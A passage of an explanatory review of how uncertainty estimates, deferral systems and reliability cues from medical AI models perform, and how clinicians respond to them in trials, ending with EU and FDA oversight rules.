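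A hospital using one good model would get better results than these, because these come from a threshold shared across models. Thresholds set separately for each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE accepted 48% to 55% of that model's answers.

Medical labels helped, but the best way to use them depended on the model and the number of labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared using all the labels to set a threshold with using half of them to train a new probe. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, retraining BICR raised the share of accepted answers from 6.8% to 37.6% across the five models. With 500 questions, retraining lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B, a strong model, from 48.7% to 5.1% because too few labels remained to set a safe threshold.

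They then examined what the retrained probe had learned. A simple classifier given the question and its category, but not the image or the answer, had an AUROC of 0.79 on SLAKE, compared with 0.70 for the probe trained on everyday images and 0.84 for the retrained one. Much of the improvement in ranking therefore came from learning which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong.

The probes also failed to detect when an answer did not depend on the image. On GMAI-MMBench, the researchers replaced each medical image with unrelated photographs and looked for answers that stayed the same. These answers were less accurate than the others, but none of the trained probes gave them lower scores, even after retraining. Only P(True) did. A doctor who sees a high score on such an answer might reasonably assume that the scan supports it.

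A 20% error tolerance among accepted answers is far too loose for most clinical uses. At a 5% tolerance, none of the methods could certify a threshold for any model. The researchers also used GPT-5-mini instead of clinicians to grade the answers, and they counted all errors as equally serious.

### Guided deferral

A system that can't safely answer every case can handle the clearer ones and pass the rest to a clinician. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system of this kind that reads a radiology report and decides whether a condition is present. The paper calls the approach guided deferral because the clinician also receives the model's prediction, with a reason for and against it.

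It makes two predictions. The model writes a probability t in its text, and a small neural network estimates a second probability ε from the hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the model's output. The system can also combine them:

μ = αε + (1 − α)t,

with α set to 0.5. To decide which cases to defer, it measures how far a prediction p is from an even chance, 2|p − 0.5|, and defers the cases with the lowest values.

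For example, if the text gives a probability of 0.6 and the hidden states give 0.9, the average is 0.75. The distance measure is 0.2 for the text, 0.8 for the hidden states and 0.5 for the average. With a cut-off of 0.3, the system would defer this case if it used the text alone, but would decide it automatically if it used the hidden states or the average.

Strong and colleagues tested the system on 100 reports of MRI scans of the lower spine. Each report required 18 decisions, one for each of three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. On the 540 test decisions, the average prediction classified cases best, with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the hidden-state prediction and 0.88 for the text prediction. But the best setups used only the hidden-state prediction to choose which cases to defer. There was weak evidence that, when fewer than 5% of cases were deferred, the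 best setup chose them by the hidden-state prediction and classified the rest by the average.

About 95% of the decisions were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 95% of the time. This imbalance also affects calibration error. Most predictions fall into the lowest bins, where the answer is easy, and these dominate the average. The researchers therefore changed each bin's weight to

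(1 − γ) · (share of cases in the bin) + γ / (number of bins),

with γ = 0.3. Suppose that only 2% of predictions fall into one of ten bins and that the scores there are off by 0.5. The bin adds 0.01 to the ordinary calibration error but 0.022 to the new one. For the hidden-state prediction, the ordinary error was 0.01 and the reweighted one 0.08. Its scores were less reliable on the rarer positive predictions than the first figure suggested.

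In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialize in the spine judged the 30 most uncertain cases. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong.

The study had no group that learned of the disagreement without seeing the reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons added. Participants who made the same mistake as the model received no guidance and moved on. A more serious limit of any system of this kind is that a clinician never sees the cases in which the model is wrong but appears certain.

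### Errors on which every sample agrees

Sampling a model several times detects some medical errors. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven open models in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, a preregistered study that has not yet passed peer review. For each question, they drew ten answers and computed the entropy of those answers. The table shows how well entropy detected wrong answers and how much accuracy improved when the system withheld the less certain half of its answers.

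| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| Where emergency patients go next (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Disagreement among the same ten answers was more useful for flagging possible errors than majority voting was for correcting them. Voting changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Prompting the models to reason in several steps or verify their answers was no more dependable. In 176 comparisons with direct answering, these prompts performed significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54.

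The AUROC varied with how often the models repeated their mistakes. On LongHealth, samples agreed 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong. For emergency patients, the figures were 83% and 79%, so wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can help sort cases for review, but that low disagreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

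A substantial number of answers are wrong even when all of a model's samples agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system in which Qwen3-8B answers a medical question eight times and retrieves evidence if the answers differ. The first eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%) from the United States medical licensing examination, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the model was unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong on 79% of those.

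Semantic entropy is zero for all unanimous answers, but other signals still gave some information about which ones were wrong. Among the unanimous licensing answers, the average log-probability of the generated text had an AUROC of 0.68, although it did worse than chance on the full set of questions (0.40). A developer who tested it only on the full set would have discarded it, even though it helps detect errors that sampling misses.

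Wang and colleagues also tried two checks of their own. The first compared the eight explanations, on the theory that they should cite the same mechanism if the answer was based on knowledge, but give different justifications if it came from a shared misconception. This reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The second retrieved evidence against the agreed answer and had the model answer again. Across three question sets, this overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones.

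Combining the two checks raised the AUROC to 0.69, and adding the log-probability raised it to 0.73. If the most favourable reported rates held for the 746 licensing answers, challenging the model with opposing evidence would overturn about 27 of the 100 wrong answers and leave 73 in place. It would also overturn about 21 correct answers.

The researchers then used Learn-then-Test to decide which unanimous answers to release, with an error tolerance of 15%. The system released 55% of these answers and withheld the rest, which lowered the error rate from the original 13.4% to 9%. All three models in the study had about 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the rates for larger models and free-text advice may differ.

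Uncertainty estimates do not flag such errors, so a hospital that releases confident answers automatically also needs a check that does not depend on the model's certainty. For example, clinicians could review a random sample of those answers to estimate how many errors the system misses.

### Why local models matter

AU-Probe, guided deferral and Reverse Probing all need hidden states, so a hospital can use them only with an open-weight model. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini in their comparison of token probabilities, because the models' interfaces did not return even those at the time.

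Local models also keep patient data inside the hospital. Eryılmaz and colleagues ran all their models locally because the agreement covering their clinical data prohibited sending the text to outside services. For the same reason, Strong and colleagues could not test commercial models on their spinal reports.

A hospital that runs a model locally may have to use a smaller one. Strong and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by training a 13-billion-parameter model on screened answers from a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needed 6 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 32 and ran about 12 times as fast. On 500 chest X-ray reports, a model trained this way had an average F-score of 0.905 across ten findings, between GPT-3.5 (0.896) and GPT-4 (0.928). Both GPT models are now old, so the gap between a small local model and the best hosted one may be larger today.

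A hospital could write summaries with a stronger commercial model and check them using scores from a local one, because Reverse Probing requires only the finished summary and the record. As with the observer probes described earlier, the scores would then not measure the writing model's own uncertainty.

Running a model locally also lets the hospital decide when the model and its settings change. A change to either can invalidate a threshold, and the hospital can recalibrate after each planned update. An outside provider, by contrast, may change a hosted model without giving the hospital time to collect new labels. Even if the model and settings stay the same, a new scanner, a different mix of cases or a new style of note can invalidate the threshold, so the hospital has to keep checking it against recent cases.

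## Clinicians' decisions when they see a reliability signal

Warnings help patients only if clinicians act on them, however well a hospital maintains its threshold. Experiments in which clinicians saw no warnings show how much a good warning could achieve. They also show that some clinicians accept too much AI advice and others too little.

### Physicians without a signal

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of how physicians handle wrong advice from a language model. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The physicians could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received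 recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

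Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this result shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The same errors in a textbook or from a colleague might have misled the physicians just as much. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice. For example, if unaided physicians would have scored 80%, the error-free recommendations raised scores by about 5 points and the flawed ones lowered them by about 7.

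The objection affects which remedy to choose. If physicians fail to check advice because it comes from a computer, a general reminder to check it might be enough. If the wrong advice is simply convincing, they need to know which recommendations to doubt.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

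Dermatologists in another experiment made the opposite mistake. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that they switched to the AI's right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where their own was wrong (an RAIR of 10.0%). They kept their own right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong (an RSR of 85.6%). The advice therefore led them to correct 139 wrong answers and abandon 82 right ones, a net gain of 57. If they had accepted all of it, they would have corrected 1,384 and abandoned 569, a net gain of 815. A signal that only made these dermatologists more cautious about the AI's advice would have helped them little.

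### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in June 2026, is the closest direct test of a reliability signal. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

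The rating was not an internal uncertainty estimate. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the plan was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The average of the three ratings set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy;
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%;
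- green only if it was 100%.

If the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 average 85, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 97 average 99, which still gives only an orange light. Many correct recommendations would probably be orange too, and even the green ones carried a standard safety warning. The display was therefore better suited to physicians who accept too much advice than to those like the dermatologists.

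One of the three raters was ChatGPT, the model that gave the advice, but it contributed a stated rating, not its token probabilities. The probabilities recorded when ChatGPT wrote its recommendations could not have revealed the errors, because the researchers added the errors afterwards. Together, the three ratings work more like a review by several readers, who may find it easier to spot an error inserted into a sound recommendation than a mistake that follows from the model's own reasoning.

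The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the rating together, so it cannot show which one helped. The benchmark accuracy was the same for every case, so physicians could use only the rating to decide which recommendations to doubt. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, each shown only one of the cues.

The outcome also measures more than whether physicians rejected wrong advice. Syfrah (2026), another site that reproduces the registry entry, gives the planned scoring. Physicians earn 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable one. They also earn 1 point for each plausible alternative diagnosis and each correct finding for or against a diagnosis. Part of the 7.6 points could therefore come from more thorough reasoning by physicians who would have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

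The preprint's abstract gives one overall difference of 7.6 points, without separate results for right and wrong advice. Very different effects could produce that figure. The table shows two hypothetical examples, assuming that the figure is an average over all six cases.

| Effect on score when the advice is wrong | Effect when it is right | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if 10% is wrong |
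|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the second row, the cues make physicians doubt good advice as well as bad, which would do harm in a clinic where only a tenth of the recommendations are wrong. The trial is good evidence that a visible reliability cue can improve physicians' work under test conditions, but weak evidence about how the cue would perform with a more accurate model.

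### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

Physicians also judge reliability from features that developers did not design as confidence signals. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues that produced the earlier RAIR and RSR figures for physicians, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw answers from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and uses a language model to answer from them. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could revise their own.

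Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded to CORA's advice depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
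| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable to pay attention to the citations. Among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But perceived support was misleading when a wrong answer came with a passage that seemed to support it, just as an uncertainty score is misleading when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

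Chanda and colleagues emphasize the 15 right answers that physicians gave up after seeing apparent support for a wrong one. However, physicians more often rejected a right answer from CORA when their own was wrong (61 times) than abandoned their own right answer for its wrong one (17 times). Accepting all of CORA's answers in these disagreements would have produced a net gain of 123 right answers instead of 93. Whether patients would be better off depends on how harmful each error is, which the experiment did not measure.

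The table does not prove that citations caused physicians to switch, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer plausible may have been more likely both to see support for it and to adopt it. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53%.

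Confidence scores may have similar effects. Chanda and colleagues argue that scores, citations and highlighted image regions all serve as evidence cues, which can affect reliance whether or not they are valid. They cite an earlier study in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had chosen them at random. A high score on a wrong answer could therefore make a physician less likely to question it, although this experiment displayed no scores.

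### Lists of alternative diagnoses

A model can also convey uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about what an AI system should show when it passes a case to a person. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, the respondents preferred a summary of the competing options. They leaned towards seeing no recommendation when the system lacked experience with similar cases.

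These are stated preferences, and an experiment with radiologists suggests that a list can have an unwanted effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

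| Format of the advice | Cases where GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 of 20 | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases by whether the explanation was correct. With the list, radiologists usually gave GPT-4's first diagnosis even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others. This cannot fully explain the three cases in which the right diagnosis was already on the list.

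Randomization did not make the formats fully comparable, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each one. The groups therefore saw wrong advice on different cases, and some of those mistakes may have been more plausible than others. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the advice was correct in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The radiologists also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who agreed with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it.

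The list in this experiment ranked the diagnoses, whereas the clinicians in the survey wanted a summary of the options when the evidence did not settle the choice between them. An unranked summary might avoid drawing attention to one answer. This design is reasonable to test, but clinicians' preference for it does not show that it would improve their decisions.

### Sound alerts that clinicians did not follow

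A warning can also fail because people do not act on it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see clinical officers with a three-year diploma. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. The model displayed a red alert when it classified something in the record as incorrect or harmful.

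An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses that came with red alerts.

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it in part | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision clinically justified | 284 |
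| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

Clinicians disregarded at least 150 alerts that gave sound advice, even assuming they also ignored all 82 alerts whose advice was neutral or worse. Among the 716 decisions the panel found unjustified, however, following the advice only in part was more common than not following it at all. At least 289 of these decisions were of the first kind, and at most 232 were of the second.

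False alarms are an unlikely explanation, since 92% of alerts came with sound advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, so lack of time may have contributed, but the trial did not test the reasons. Unlike an uncertainty display, the alerts pointed to a possible problem in the clinician's record without indicating how reliable the model was. A clinician who knew the 92% figure would have had a better reason to act on them.

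The model improved the officers' notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but did not measurably improve their patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A display can therefore change what clinicians write without detectably affecting their patients' health, and most experiments on reliability signals end long before patient outcomes are known.

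### The missing test of an internal estimate

None of these experiments showed clinicians a number computed from the advising model's own probabilities, sampled answers or hidden states. No published trial seems to have done this with a language model and measured how often clinicians then accepted right and wrong advice, although a small or very recent one could exist.

Some research comes close to testing how a reliability signal affects clinicians' decisions. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), cited in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how explanations and AI confidence affect trust, diagnostic performance and mental effort in breast cancer care. Strong and colleagues' pilot study used an internal uncertainty estimate to select cases for review, but it had no comparison group.

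*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes how semantic entropy could fit into a radiologist's work. When a clinician asks about an image, the system samples 15 answers and computes their semantic entropy. The researchers applied this method to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Such a filter is useful only if clinicians do better without the answers it removes, which depends on their decisions as well as on the model.

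Developers could also use the score without displaying it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes that a medical model should offer a recommendation only when its confidence is high, because clinicians have to verify every suggestion and a wrong one may bias them. As with any form of abstention, clinicians would still see the errors the model makes with high confidence, and they might trust these more once they learned that the system withholds low-confidence recommendations.

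A proper test would need many participants, because the most important cases are rare. To test whether a score helps physicians resist wrong advice, researchers need decisions in which the physician is right at first and the model is wrong. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA experiment were of this kind. Suppose a score raised the share of these decisions in which physicians keep their right answer from 65% to 80%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power takes about 135 such decisions in each of two groups. At the rate in the CORA experiment, each group would have to make about 2,070 decisions in total, which is about 130 physicians answering 16 questions each. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar.

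Planting errors in half the cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, reduces the number of participants a study needs. But this method is unsuitable for testing an internal estimate, which has to come from mistakes the model made itself. Researchers could instead select real mistakes and correct answers from a large set of the model's responses, keep each response's score, and show a third group the same scores in shuffled order. If the real scores helped no more than the shuffled ones, physicians would be responding to the presence of a score rather than the information in it.

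### What the oversight rules ask for

Regulators expect clinicians to catch a system's errors but do not generally require the system to indicate which answers are doubtful. Once Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes effect, developers will have to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for triaging emergency patients, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The article also names automation bias and requires that the design help overseers stay aware of it.

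It does not prescribe a confidence score for each answer. A developer might try to meet the automation bias requirement with training or a general notice, but the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. Clinicians benefit from being able to override answers only if they can tell which ones to override.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. LaRocco and colleagues describe two of its recent guidance documents. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA assumes that these devices "rely on the human to interpret the AI outputs and ultimately make clinical decisions". It asks developers for evidence such as overall accuracy and results for subgroups of patients. In guidance from January 2026, the FDA distinguishes more clearly between decision-support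 software that counts as a device and software that does not, and it places autonomous agents under its regulation.

That line depends partly on human oversight. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software can fall outside the definition of a device only if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The CORA experiment suggests that this condition may not prevent over-reliance. Its physicians could see the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one.

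LaRocco and colleagues argue that regulators should require more than average performance figures from systems that prescribe drugs autonomously. They want these systems to give calibrated confidence for each decision, refer low-confidence cases to a clinician automatically, and state whether the doubt comes from the model or from the case. Most of the clinicians they surveyed would not permit autonomous prescribing without referral based on confidence. Even for the least controversial use, refilling low-risk prescriptions for patients without complex conditions, only 23.5% supported letting AI act without a clinician's approval.

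The survey also asked who should bear responsibility when a patient is harmed. Clinicians assigned more of it to organizations than to individuals, but accepted a larger share themselves if the system had referred the case to them for review. A reliability signal could therefore shift liability towards clinicians, even if nobody has shown that it helps them make the right decision.
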